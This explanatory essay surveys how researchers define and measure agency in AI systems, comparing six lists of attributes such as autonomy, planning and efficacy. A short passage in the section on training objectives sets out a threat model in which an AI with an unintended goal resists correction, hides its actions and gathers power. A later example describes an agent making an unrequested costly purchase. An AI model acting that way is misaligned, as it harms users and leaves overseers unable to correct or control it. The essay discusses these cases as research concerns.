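# Degrees and kinds of agency in AI systems, and which of them are dangerous

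## What does it mean to call an AI system more or less agentic?

One definition of an agent in artificial intelligence is a system that observes its surroundings and acts in them in ways that serve goals. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of such systems, traces the notion back to the cybernetics of the 1940s and finds no widely accepted definition. Regulators have not agreed on one either. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), says there is "no consensus on what defines an agent" and instead lists some common features, mainly that agents plan and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

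Agency comes in degrees. A motion-sensitive light switch responds to its surroundings, but hardly anyone would call it an agent. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, consider a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room, starts up now and then to check for dust, and switches itself on or off accordingly. They see little reason not to call it an agent, as long as we remember how limited an agent it is. A system's agenticness is the degree to which it has the attributes of an agent. An attribute of agency is a separable property that contributes to agenticness, such as planning. Researchers have published several competing lists of these attributes. A system's agency profile gives its level on each of several attributes without combining them into one score.

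A goal is an outcome, or sometimes a way of behaving, that a system's choices favour over the alternatives. A plan is a sequence of actions that a system chooses because of where the sequence leads. Affordances are the actions open to a system, including its tools, its permissions and its influence on people. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "action space" for much the same thing. Autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction or approval. An agent that stops for a person's approval at every step has little autonomy, even if it has many tools.

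### From language model to agent

Most systems that people now call AI agents have a language model at their core, and developers build them in stages. In pretraining, a learning algorithm adjusts the billions of numbers inside a neural network until the network predicts well how a huge body of text continues. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards the good attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the network to make similar outputs more likely. The resulting model still keeps nothing from one request to the next. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, calls it a "stateless inference engine". Developers then add scaffolding, which is software that gives the model a goal, carries out the actions its output specifies, feeds the results back in, and runs the model again, with a memory that lasts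 from one turn to the next.

Plenty of older software also runs unattended for months. Foster's example is an automated trading system, which acts alone but follows strategies that analysts wrote beforehand. An agent built on a language model plans its actions after it receives the goal, and it uses tools without anyone having specified the steps in advance.

### Five systems

The candidates for the title of agent are a mixed lot, and five of them give an idea of the range.

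- A satnav holds a map, the car's position and reports of traffic. It computes a route to the destination that the driver enters, and computes another when the driver misses a turn or a road clogs up. The driver does the steering.
- A chess engine takes a position, searches through possible continuations, scores the positions they lead to and returns a move. In some engines people wrote the scoring rules. AlphaZero, which Chai and Railton discuss, learned its own by playing against itself.
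- A pretrained language model, before any reinforcement learning or scaffolding, continues text. Given the first half of a letter, it produces a likely second half.
- A recommender system picks which videos, posts or products each user of a service sees next. It learns from records of what earlier users clicked on, watched or bought.
- A coding agent of 2026 with internet access receives a request in ordinary language, say to fix a bug. It reads the code, edits files, runs tests, looks things up online and installs what it needs. If the environment does not support some library, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes, an agent of this kind finds another way to get on with the task.

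### Definitions from behaviour

Some definitions of agency are based only on what a system does. The most formal of these comes from economics. In expected utility theory, every possible outcome has a number, called its utility, and an agent is something that picks the action whose outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probability.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example. A mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips the wrong way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth 0, going right has an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left has 0.30. A mouse that goes right acts as if it were maximising expected utility. This description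 is useful because it predicts that the mouse will go left once it learns that the cheese has probably moved to the left.

Any system with a fixed pattern of behaviour, even a brick, maximises some utility function. To construct one, let *U*(*h*, *a*) be 1 if the system takes action *a* after *h*, where *h* is everything that has happened so far, and 0 otherwise. The AI researcher Richard Ngo rejects expected utility as an account of agency because, if practically any behaviour counts as maximising something, the theory gives no guidance about what a powerful AI would do. One could instead claim only that a system maximises utility over simple outcomes, like cheese. Developers often reward such outcomes in training, so this narrower claim may well hold for many of the systems they build. But the theorem alone doesn't support that prediction, which also depends on facts about training.

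The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives a non-numerical version in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using the example of someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could trace the electricity through the circuits (the physical stance) or work through the program (the design stance), but against a good machine both are hopeless in practice. So the player asks what the most rational move would be, given the goals of chess and the information the machine has about the board. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. An intentional system is one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict this way. The prediction doesn't depend on whether the machine really has beliefs and desires. Dennett remarks that a player may refuse to talk about the machine in these terms, but will then have to accept losing to it.

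Ngo objects that the stance only works for an observer who already has a good idea of the system's likely goals. In chess, the rules supply the goal. Dennett also imagines unfamiliar creatures on a distant planet, whose goals an observer can infer from natural selection, since creatures that have lasted presumably behave in ways that favour survival and reproduction. An observer has no comparable basis for inferring the goals of a neural network with a trillion parameters. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the same problem in practice. One can guess a dog's drives and work back from its actions to its beliefs, but a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and many different pairs of them fit the same behaviour.

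How much this objection matters depends on what one wants to predict. A user's request gives a coding agent a goal, and "it will try to get the tests to pass" is a good prediction. The objection matters much more when one wants to know whether the agent also favours some outcome that nobody asked for.

Kenton and colleagues define agency by how a system's behaviour would change. An agent is a system that would adapt its policy, meaning its rule for what to do in which situation, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adjust to a wider pipe. Neither is a thermostat, which would carry on as before if its heater were swapped for a cooler. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about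 the swap. Kenton and colleagues say the same distinction applies to most systems produced by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts, but the finished network, with its parameters frozen, generally does not.

This test is clearer than Dennett's, and it rules out the brick. It is harder to apply to language models with scaffolding. Their parameters are also frozen, but an error message in their input can show that a command no longer does what it used to, and a coding agent will then often choose a different one. Some of the adaptation therefore happens while the system is running instead of during training.

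### Definitions from what happens inside

A second family of definitions is based on the computation that produces the behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a similar split among philosophers. Instrumentalists such as Dennett think it is right to ascribe mental states to a system whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well, while realists require the system to actually have the right internal states.

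*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives the cognitive definition that AI safety researchers cite most. It calls a system an optimiser if the system is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on some objective, and if that objective is "explicitly represented within the system". Its standard example of a non-optimiser is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but runs no search. A human designer searched through possible ways to close a bottle. Similarly, a learning algorithm searches for parameters that make an ordinary image classifier accurate, but the classifier itself need not search for anything. A network could, however, learn to run its own planning algorithm, predicting the results of several plans and choosing among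 them. Two networks might behave identically on every test even if only one of them was an optimiser.

Ngo thinks this definition is a promising start but sees two problems. First, it relies on the phrase "explicitly represented", but it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly, so the definition might exclude people. Second, it covers too much. Gradient descent, the usual learning algorithm for neural networks, counts as an optimiser because it repeatedly adjusts the parameters in whichever direction reduces the error at that moment. A person planning a career also searches for what scores well, but looks years ahead and compares whole courses of action. The definition doesn't distinguish between the two, and that difference is most of what one wants to know when judging danger. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search gives a system coherent objectives,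 but say in a footnote that search may turn out to be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

Even so, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives two good reasons to look inside a system. An agent that keeps failing to reach a goal may have the goal but lack the skill, and an agent with bad goals may behave well as long as doing so serves those goals. The researchers therefore combine behavioural tests with probes, small programs that try to decode an agent's picture of its environment and its multi-step plans from the network's internal activity. What the probes find is evidence about the agent's goals, but it still needs interpretation. The definitions of goal-directedness and planning also involve both behaviour and internal workings. Goal-directedness is how far a preference for some outcomes over others explains a system's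 behaviour, which an observer can begin to assess from outside, whereas planning concerns how the system arrives at what it does.

### The training objective and the system's own goal

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what designers optimise a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. The training objective (their "base objective") is the score, written by programmers, that the learning algorithm uses to shape the system. The system's own goal (their "mesa-objective") is whatever the finished system uses to choose among its options. Training produces this goal without anyone writing it down, and ensures only that it led to good scores in the situations that came up during training.

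In their example, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes, so nothing in training favours the intended goal. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for a door, or it may head just as competently for the red objects. In the second case, its navigation skill has carried over to the new maze but the intended goal has not.

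They also offer an analogy to biological evolution, though they do not expect it to stand up to intense scrutiny. Evolution selects organisms for passing on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, pursue no goals and only follow rules of thumb that selection has favoured. Humans do pursue goals, but these differ so much from spreading their genes that many people choose not to have children.

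So training a recommender system to increase viewing time does not show that the system has viewing time as a goal. It may only have learned which videos tend to follow which. With a coding agent, we also need to distinguish the agent's goals from the task in the user's request. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the goals of today's AI agents, leaving the agents to choose sub-goals and carry out plans. An assigned task is the agent's own goal only to the extent that training has made the agent favour the outcomes its users ask for.

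People worry that training could leave a capable agentic system with a goal its developers did not intend. Once the developers notice, they will want to correct the system or switch it off, and either would interfere with its goal. A system that can foresee this might resist correction, hide what it is doing, or gather resources and influence until people can no longer stop it. Kenton and colleagues cite resources and self-preservation as things an agent may seek because they help with other goals. Whether a given system would seek them depends on its agency profile as well as its goal. An AI could also end up with power over people without seeking it, if people hand that power over.

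## Why is it not enough to ask whether a system is an agent?

OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic uses the word for systems in which a language model decides for itself how to carry out a task and which tools to use. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes both definitions and notes that people also use the word for a system that calls tools, a system that pursues an objective over many steps and a system that adapts its behaviour over time. A test designed for one of these may miss what matters about another. The confusion also affects ordinary users. The paper cites a study in which some people did not understand when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it any instruction because they couldn't tell how far it would go.

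### High on one attribute, low on another

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook rates a recommender system trained by reinforcement learning to maximise viewing time. It gets a high mark for goal-directedness and very low marks for having a body and for reflecting on its own goals. The high mark is debatable, because Crook infers it from the training objective, which may not be the system's own goal. Crook also gives the system a low to moderate mark for autonomy, because it does nothing until a user prompts it. But acting unprompted is different from acting unsupervised, and nobody approves the system's recommendations before users see them. If autonomy means acting without human direction or approval, the mark should be high.

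*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates four older systems from 0 to 5 on four attributes. One attribute, efficacy, is how much a system can change its surroundings, weighted by how much those surroundings matter to people. Two others are goal complexity, which is how intricate a goal the system can pursue, and generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it can handle.

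| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These scores are rough. AlphaGo gets a 3 for autonomy because it chooses its moves without help, although people have to start and end its games. Still, it scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy and lower on every other attribute. Anyone who calls only one of them an agent has to base that judgment on a single attribute.

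A system's profile can also change while the model inside it stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. Both could use the same model, so we can't say whether a model is an agent without knowing which tools and permissions it has.

### Which attribute does the harm?

It is hard to think of an observation that would count against the claim that agency makes AI dangerous. Someone who holds this view can say that a harmless system was not enough of an agent and that a harmful one was.

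Claims about particular attributes are easier to test than claims about agency in general. For example, the claim that goal-directed systems resist being switched off is false as it stands. The essay *Agency from a causal perspective* points out that satnavs and recommender systems, which are somewhat goal-directed, show no drive to preserve themselves. Someone who still expects resistance from more capable systems has to say what else is needed, perhaps knowledge that an off switch exists or a goal that extends beyond the current task. An experiment could then vary that attribute and hold the others fixed.

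*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) studies how far people regard an AI as the cause of an outcome. Its experiments varied the AI's autonomy, meaning its freedom from outside control, but not its efficacy, its generality or the complexity of its goals. The paper uses "agency" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, and explains that it does so because autonomy is the only component it varied. Its results therefore apply to autonomy. Reporting them as results about agency would extend them to systems with more tools or more complex goals, which the experiments did not compare.

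Crook sets out four conditions for blaming a harm on a system's agency profile:

- A person suffers harm by acting against their own considered, longer-term goals while dealing with the system.
- The system behaves as if it were maximising something that depends on the person doing so.
- The harm would have been milder or absent if the system had lacked its agential properties, such as flexibility and learning.
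- The harm would have been milder or absent if the person had recognised the system as an agent.

Crook applies these conditions to compulsive video watching, and cites a study that linked recommender systems to excessive use of video sites. The condition about recognition has the weakest support. Crook calls it the most contentious, and offers only experiments in which people responded differently to a system when researchers described it in different words. The condition about agential properties removes all of those properties at once, so we can't use it to tell whether flexibility, learning or goal-directedness caused the harm, which would require removing them one at a time.

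If the recognition condition holds, a recommender that looked more like an agent might do less harm. People recognise agents partly by their bodies and by movement that starts from within. A recommender has neither, so its users are not on their guard, which is part of the danger.

Remedies also depend on the attribute. For a highly autonomous system, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend continuous monitoring and a way to override it. A system with high efficacy needs safety measures and an assessment of the damage it could do, particularly if it controls physical equipment. Basic controls may be enough for a system confined to a simulation. When a system has complex goals, its work is hard to check. A supervisor can compare a document summary with one that a person wrote, but has no similar reference for a long plan that trades several values against each other. A regulator who knows only that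 a system is "an agent" has no basis for choosing among these measures.

### Two systems with the same average

Even when the attributes are measured separately, averaging them into a single number causes problems, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose some harm depends on planning, affordances and autonomy, and someone has scored two systems from 0 to 1 on each. System A scores 0.9 for planning, 0.1 for affordances and 0.9 for autonomy. It plans far ahead and nobody supervises it, but it can do very little. System B scores 0.6, 0.65 and 0.65. Both systems average 0.63.

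Now read each score as the probability that the system gets past one obstacle to doing the harm, and assume that the three probabilities are independent. If the harm requires getting past all three obstacles, we multiply:

- System A: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.08
- System B: 0.6 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.25

System B is about three times as dangerous. If getting past any one obstacle were enough, system A would be more dangerous, because it would fail to do harm with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.01, compared with 0.4 × 0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 0.05 for system B. Both systems have the same average, so we can't use it to tell which one to worry about.

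The average is also a bad guide to how changing a system affects the probability of harm. Suppose both systems get more tools, which raises their affordances by 0.2 and their averages by 0.07. The probability of the harm that needs all three attributes triples for A, from 0.08 to 0.24, but rises by less than a third for B, from 0.25 to 0.33.

It is better to keep the separate scores and estimate each harm separately than to use the product as a single score. The product could work for this harm, and it falls to zero when any factor does, which is why some researchers hope that removing one attribute is enough to make a system safe. But other harms need other formulas, and in Crook's case some attributes would have to lower the estimate of harm.

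Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels are ranks. Nobody knows whether the step from 2 to 3 in autonomy is as large as the step from 2 to 3 in generality, so averaging or multiplying the levels doesn't produce a very meaningful number. The attributes also aren't independent, since a system that plans well may find ways to get tools that nobody gave it.

The same problem can arise within one attribute. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel determine a system's efficacy from the strength of its influence and the kind of environment it acts in. Level 3 includes a system with sweeping control over a simulated world, a system with moderate influence that acts only through people, and a robot that can do only a few minor things. *Active Inference* (2026) similarly argues that "levels" of autonomy treat several dimensions as one spectrum. How finely to divide an attribute depends on the purpose. Two components of autonomy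 are worth scoring separately if they matter to different harms.

A single scale is sometimes useful. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades self-driving cars on six levels of automation, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that regulators have generally relied on a scale of this kind. It works because cars have much the same job, surroundings and physical powers, so autonomy is the main thing that varies. General-purpose AI agents differ in their jobs, surroundings and powers as well as in their autonomy.

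### When is one system more agentic than another?

According to Dung in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, A is more agentic than B without qualification if A is at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one. This is a partial order, meaning that it can leave some pairs unranked. The two invented systems above are unranked because A is higher on planning and autonomy, while B is higher on affordances.

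Only three of the six possible pairs of the four systems in the table can be ranked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools ranks above both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo's car ranks above AlphaGo. Waymo's car and Claude can't be ranked against each other because the car is higher on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality.

Longer lists of attributes leave more pairs of systems unranked. If a system's scores on *n* attributes were independent and no two systems ever tied, the probability that one of two random systems would score higher on every attribute would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is one in two for two attributes, one in eight for four and one in 128 for eight. Attributes of real systems probably rise together to some extent, so the true figures should be higher. Even so, with a long list, "more agentic" is likely to have a clear meaning only for some pairs. Dung suggests that people who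 use the phrase for other pairs may have one particular attribute in mind, and should say which one.

Partial orders also appear in theoretical biology. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes one for living things instead of an evolutionary ladder, which ranks each kind of organism above or below every other.

A higher rank guarantees at least as much danger only for harms that none of the attributes makes less likely. If Crook is right about compulsive video watching, at least one attribute makes it less likely, so a higher-ranked system could pose less risk of it.

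### Is agency a natural kind?

The argument so far has assumed that "agency" is a sensible heading for these attributes. A natural kind is a category, such as "gold", that reflects how the world is divided up and not just what people care about. "Weed" is not a natural kind, because what makes a plant a weed is that gardeners don't want it. Some critics think "agency" is more like "weed" in that it depends on people's interests.

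Their argument starts with people, whose behaviour comes from a mix of impulses, habits, emotions and deliberation. Calling a person an agent is a convenient summary of that mix. The philosopher Derek Parfit took a similar view of personal identity. He thought that once we know all the facts about someone's body, memories and character over time, there is no further fact about whether this is still the same person. Calling someone an agent works well enough among human beings, who are all built alike, but calling an AI an agent may suggest things about it that aren't true.

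One suggestion is that every agent is an imperfect version of an ideal agent, which maximises expected utility, and that AI systems will come closer to this ideal as they improve. The best-known argument for this is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they had at the start, only poorer. This is supposed to show that competent agents will end up with preferences that fit a utility function. But a utility function also requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or counts them as exactly equal, which the money pump doesn't establish. A person may have no preference between a career as a good lawyer and one as a good writer, and still not count them as equal, since a small rise in the lawyer's salary would not make them prefer law. Such a person can avoid losing money this way by swapping only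 for things they strictly prefer.

The best reply to the critics is to concede their point about the word "agent" and keep using the attributes. Whether a plant will choke the lettuces depends on how fast it grows and spreads, and a botanist can measure both without a theory of weeds. Dung allows for this with what he calls the pragmatic reading, on which an account of agency has to be useful for comparing systems but need not capture any independent fact about what agency is. Chai and Railton also prefer several dimensions to a canonical definition. Researchers already measure some attributes this way. Psychologists don't have to decide whether an animal is an agent before testing whether it acts for the sake of an outcome or from habit. They train it to work for a food, then make the food unappealing and see whether it still does the work.

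Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make trouble for this reply, because their argument applies to the attributes as well. They take four common conditions for agency and argue that each depends on a choice by the observer:

- An agent needs a boundary, but one can draw the boundary of a person holding a stick with or without the stick.
- It must be the source of its own actions. Kenton and colleagues grant that the answer their own test gives depends on which variables one puts into the causal model.
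- It must have a goal, but one can credit even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees with the goal of doing so.
- It must adapt. A fixed rule for what to do in each situation is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not if only a change of rule counts.

Abel and colleagues call such a set of choices a reference frame. A coding agent that tries another command after an error message counts as adaptive in one frame but not in another.

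*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It instead proposes three ordered classes of information processing, with genuine agency only in the highest. If that is right, a real boundary separates agents from everything else, but we would still need to know which attributes lead to which harms.

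A quantity can depend on a frame and still be objective. A passenger who walks forward through a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, and anyone can measure both. The harder problem is that Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary and leave open how to make it. For safety questions, a sensible default is to draw the boundary around everything that acts together: the model, its scaffolding, its tools and its permissions. A researcher who tests the model alone may get a different score, so a score means little unless the researcher also reports the frame.

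The natural-kind objection still has some force. Once we know a system's profile, whether to call it an agent is only a decision about where to draw a line. Such lines can be useful, for instance in law, where a rule either applies to a system or doesn't. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) draws one by setting minimum requirements for being an agent, and then defines levels on five dimensions. The objection also means that we can't infer one attribute from another just because both fall under "agency". For example, we need separate evidence that planning and a drive for self-preservation go together in advanced AI systems, though they may well do so, perhaps because training rewards the combination, as evolution has in many animals.

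### Is agency something a model has?

*Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on a symposium about philosophy and AI, describes a tension between how computer scientists and philosophers use the word "agent". AI researchers often describe agents without assuming that they have subjective experience or moral responsibility. But some sociologists and anthropologists think agency requires responsibility.

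*Agents without Agency*, by Timaite and Castelle, argues that agency is not a property of an individual person or machine. People attribute it to each other, and to things, in particular social settings. When they do, they also attribute accountability, which includes being open to praise and blame, having a right to act and owing something to others. Timaite and Castelle quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". They also draw on the sociologist Fabian Anicker and his colleagues, who propose studying when people start treating AI systems as agents, instead of asking what agency really is. People differ in whether they treat a system this way. In one experiment, ChatGPT seemed like an agent to some participants and not to others.

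On this view it makes no sense to say that AI is becoming "increasingly agentic", and Timaite and Castelle criticise Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for building on definitions that treat agency as an individual's property. Timaite and Castelle also warn that a company that persuades the public that its model is an agent can blame the model when something goes wrong. If the law treated AI systems as persons, companies might avoid liability this way, which they call "agency washing".

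Much of this can be true without affecting the attributes. If a coding agent has permission to delete a database, whether people consider it an agent does not affect whether it does so. Timaite and Castelle's own account of agency includes both accountability and what they call flexibility, which means controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. One can test whether a system anticipates reactions without deciding whom to blame for what it does.

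Dung goes further and sets aside all research on how people attribute agency to machines, because superficial features such as appearance sway people's judgements. That is reasonable for a theory of agency but less so for a study of harm, since misjudgements may contribute to it, as Crook argues for recommender systems.

The relational view is right about autonomy and affordances, which depend heavily on what people allow. Anthropic studied this in its own products around the time of Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more freedom. Across millions of interactions, about 73 percent of the model's tool uses appeared to have a person in the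 loop. The newsletter Latent Space summarizes Anthropic's interpretation as the view that the model, user and product jointly produce autonomy. A figure for Claude's autonomy therefore needs a note on who was using it and with which settings.

We also can't tell from a profile who should answer for a harm. A high score for autonomy means somebody let the system act without approval, which is a reason to look more closely at that person or company. Timaite and Castelle mention that California has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate within set limits, in combination with insurance. They see such a licence as society's way of granting agency. It can also be read more simply as a decision about how much autonomy to allow, where, and who pays for accidents.

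## Which attributes have been proposed, and how do the lists compare?

The six main lists of attributes date from 2020 to 2025. They were written for different purposes, which explains much of what each list contains.

- Ngo wanted to know which future AIs would seek power over people. The list, from 2020, has six traits: self-awareness (the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world), planning (it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones), consequentialism (it chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes), scale (its choices are sensitive to effects far away and far in the future), coherence (it is unified behind the plan it judges best) and flexibility (it adapts its plans as circumstances change).
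- Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to anticipate harms, including delayed ones, before new systems cause them. They use four characteristics. Underspecification is how far a system can accomplish a goal without instructions on how to do it. Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a person in between. Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve one measurable objective. Long-term planning is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.
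- Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, proposed duties for the companies and people that build and use agents. They define agenticness as how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". They split it into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution.
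- Dung, a philosopher, wanted an account that works for animals as well as machines. It has five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Intentionality here means acting for reasons that the system can reflect on and then endorse or revise.
- Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wanted rules that vary with the kind of agent. They compared seven definitions from computer science, settled on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and divided each into levels from 0 to 5.
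- Brinnae Bent's *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* is meant to give researchers a common vocabulary. A system counts as an agent only if it has a measurable effect on its environment, pursues goals through several steps, and keeps track of the state of its environment between interactions. Bent then grades agents as threshold, intermediate or advanced on environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, and autonomy.

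Chan and colleagues illustrate a difference in degree of agency with the task of compiling a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers and writes the text. With a more agentic system, the user only provides the topic. They no longer have to specify which papers are relevant, and may no longer be able to.

All six lists treat their attributes as matters of degree, but three also set a minimum for being an agent at all. Dung requires some goal-directedness, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel require a goal and some influence on an environment. Bent sets a higher minimum, which excludes simple chatbots and many recommender systems. A language model with tools may or may not meet it, depending on how developers have connected the tools.

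*Active Inference* describes an older, "weak" notion of agency that AI researchers inherited, with four properties: running independently, communicating with people, perceiving and reacting, and taking the initiative towards a goal. None of the six lists has communication as a separate item. Some of the six lists are already used elsewhere. *The AI Agent Index* uses Chan and colleagues' four properties to characterise agentic systems, and *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) uses Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four to judge tests of agents for government work.

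### Where the lists match

The table below compares the six lists. The first column uses one name for each attribute and notes whether it belongs mainly to the model, the deployment or the system's relation to people. A dash means the list does not include that attribute.

| Attribute | Ngo | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Dung | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
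| Goal-directedness (model) | consequentialism | goal-directedness | assumed | goal-directedness, intentionality | goal complexity | goal-directed behaviour |
| Planning (model) | planning | long-term planning | goal complexity, environmental complexity | planning | goal complexity | goal-directed behaviour |
| Adaptability (model) | flexibility | underspecification, in part | adaptability | autonomy, at its high level | goal complexity | learning and adaptation |
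| Generality (model) | – | – | goal complexity, environmental complexity | – | generality | – |
| Situational awareness (model) | self-awareness | – | – | – | – | – |
| Coherence (model) | coherence | – | – | goal-directedness, in part | – | – |
| Scope of goals (model) | scale | – | – | – | – | – |
| Memory (deployment) | – | – | – | – | – | temporal coherence |
| Affordances (deployment) | – | directness of impact, in part | environmental complexity | efficacy | efficacy | environmental interaction |
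| Autonomy (people) | – | underspecification, directness of impact | independent execution | autonomy, efficacy | autonomy | autonomy |

"Goal complexity" has the most meanings of any term in these lists. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel base their lower levels on how long and branching a task is, but level 5 also requires a system to generate its own goals. A system could become very good at other people's tasks without generating its own goals. Shavit and colleagues use the term both for how hard a goal would be for a person and for how wide a range of goals the system could achieve. They also say that agenticness is distinct from the generality of a system's capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with counting the range of goals.

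Researchers who have tried to match the lists disagree about where to put Shavit and colleagues' goal complexity. Bent pairs it with Chan and colleagues' long-term planning, while *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) groups it with underspecification and goal-directedness. Both groupings are defensible because a complex goal usually takes planning and usually comes without complete instructions. But a goal complexity score from one framework can't replace a planning score from another.

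Definitions of "autonomy" are almost as inconsistent. For Dung, a system has minimal autonomy if it can start acting by itself, and high autonomy if it also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in. By this definition, ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it waits for a prompt. Dung puts human supervision under efficacy, which is low when a person supervises and corrects the system, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put it under autonomy. So a coding agent that waits for a request and then works all night unsupervised lacks autonomy on Dung's account but has a lot of it on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's.

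Chan and colleagues avoid the word as a heading because they think it combines several distinct things. Their example is a factory robot, which runs for long periods without an operator but, in their view, has no agency because it stays within the factory and affects only the product. The distinction seems sensible, but none of their four characteristics measures how wide a system's effects are. The robot does affect the world without a person in between. It would score low on underspecification, but that is not the reason they give for saying it has no agency.

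Two of Bent's terms look like Ngo's but mean something else. Bent's "temporal coherence" is mostly memory. A vacuum robot reaches the intermediate level because it stores maps, its cleaning history and its charger's location. Foster calls much the same attribute persistence. Ngo's coherence concerns whether a system's goals are consistent, and a system with perfect memory could still pursue conflicting goals. Bent's "state awareness" is a record of the environment, whereas Ngo's self-awareness requires the system to know that it is part of that environment.

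### Model, deployment and people

The grouping in the table matters because different people control different attributes. In Shavit and colleagues' account, the developer trains the model, the deployer connects it to tools and builds the product, and the user gives it a task. In their example, a user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

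The developer could have prevented this with a more reliable model, the deployer by requiring approval for purchases, and the user by not letting an unreliable system spend money. The last two remedies are much quicker because they don't require retraining the model, but approval helps only if the person asked to give it actually looks at the purchase.

Several of the listed attributes belong to more than one of these groups. Shavit and colleagues, for example, list independent execution, which is how far a system can reliably achieve its goals with limited human intervention or supervision. A system may run with little supervision because it is skilled enough not to need more, or because nobody is watching. Only skill is a property of the model, and a lack of supervision is worrying precisely when the model doesn't have the skill to work without it.

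Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy, which combines influence with environment, also belongs to more than one group. Influence depends on both the model and its tools, while the deployer chooses the environment. Their matrix of levels is equivalent to adding a score for influence (1 for constrained, 2 for intermediate, 3 for comprehensive) to a score for environment (0 for simulated, 1 for mediated, where the system acts only through people, and 2 for physical). A system that can only observe gets 0 in any environment.

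Even goal complexity depends partly on the scaffolding around the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that memory lets the same model carry out plans that extend over time, and memory often comes from the scaffolding. Scoring a model before its release therefore means estimating what it could do with scaffolding that may not exist yet.

### Scales of autonomy

Some scales measure only autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme companies can use to sort their agents by risk, traces these scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for operating undersea equipment remotely. It adopts a newer scale from Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

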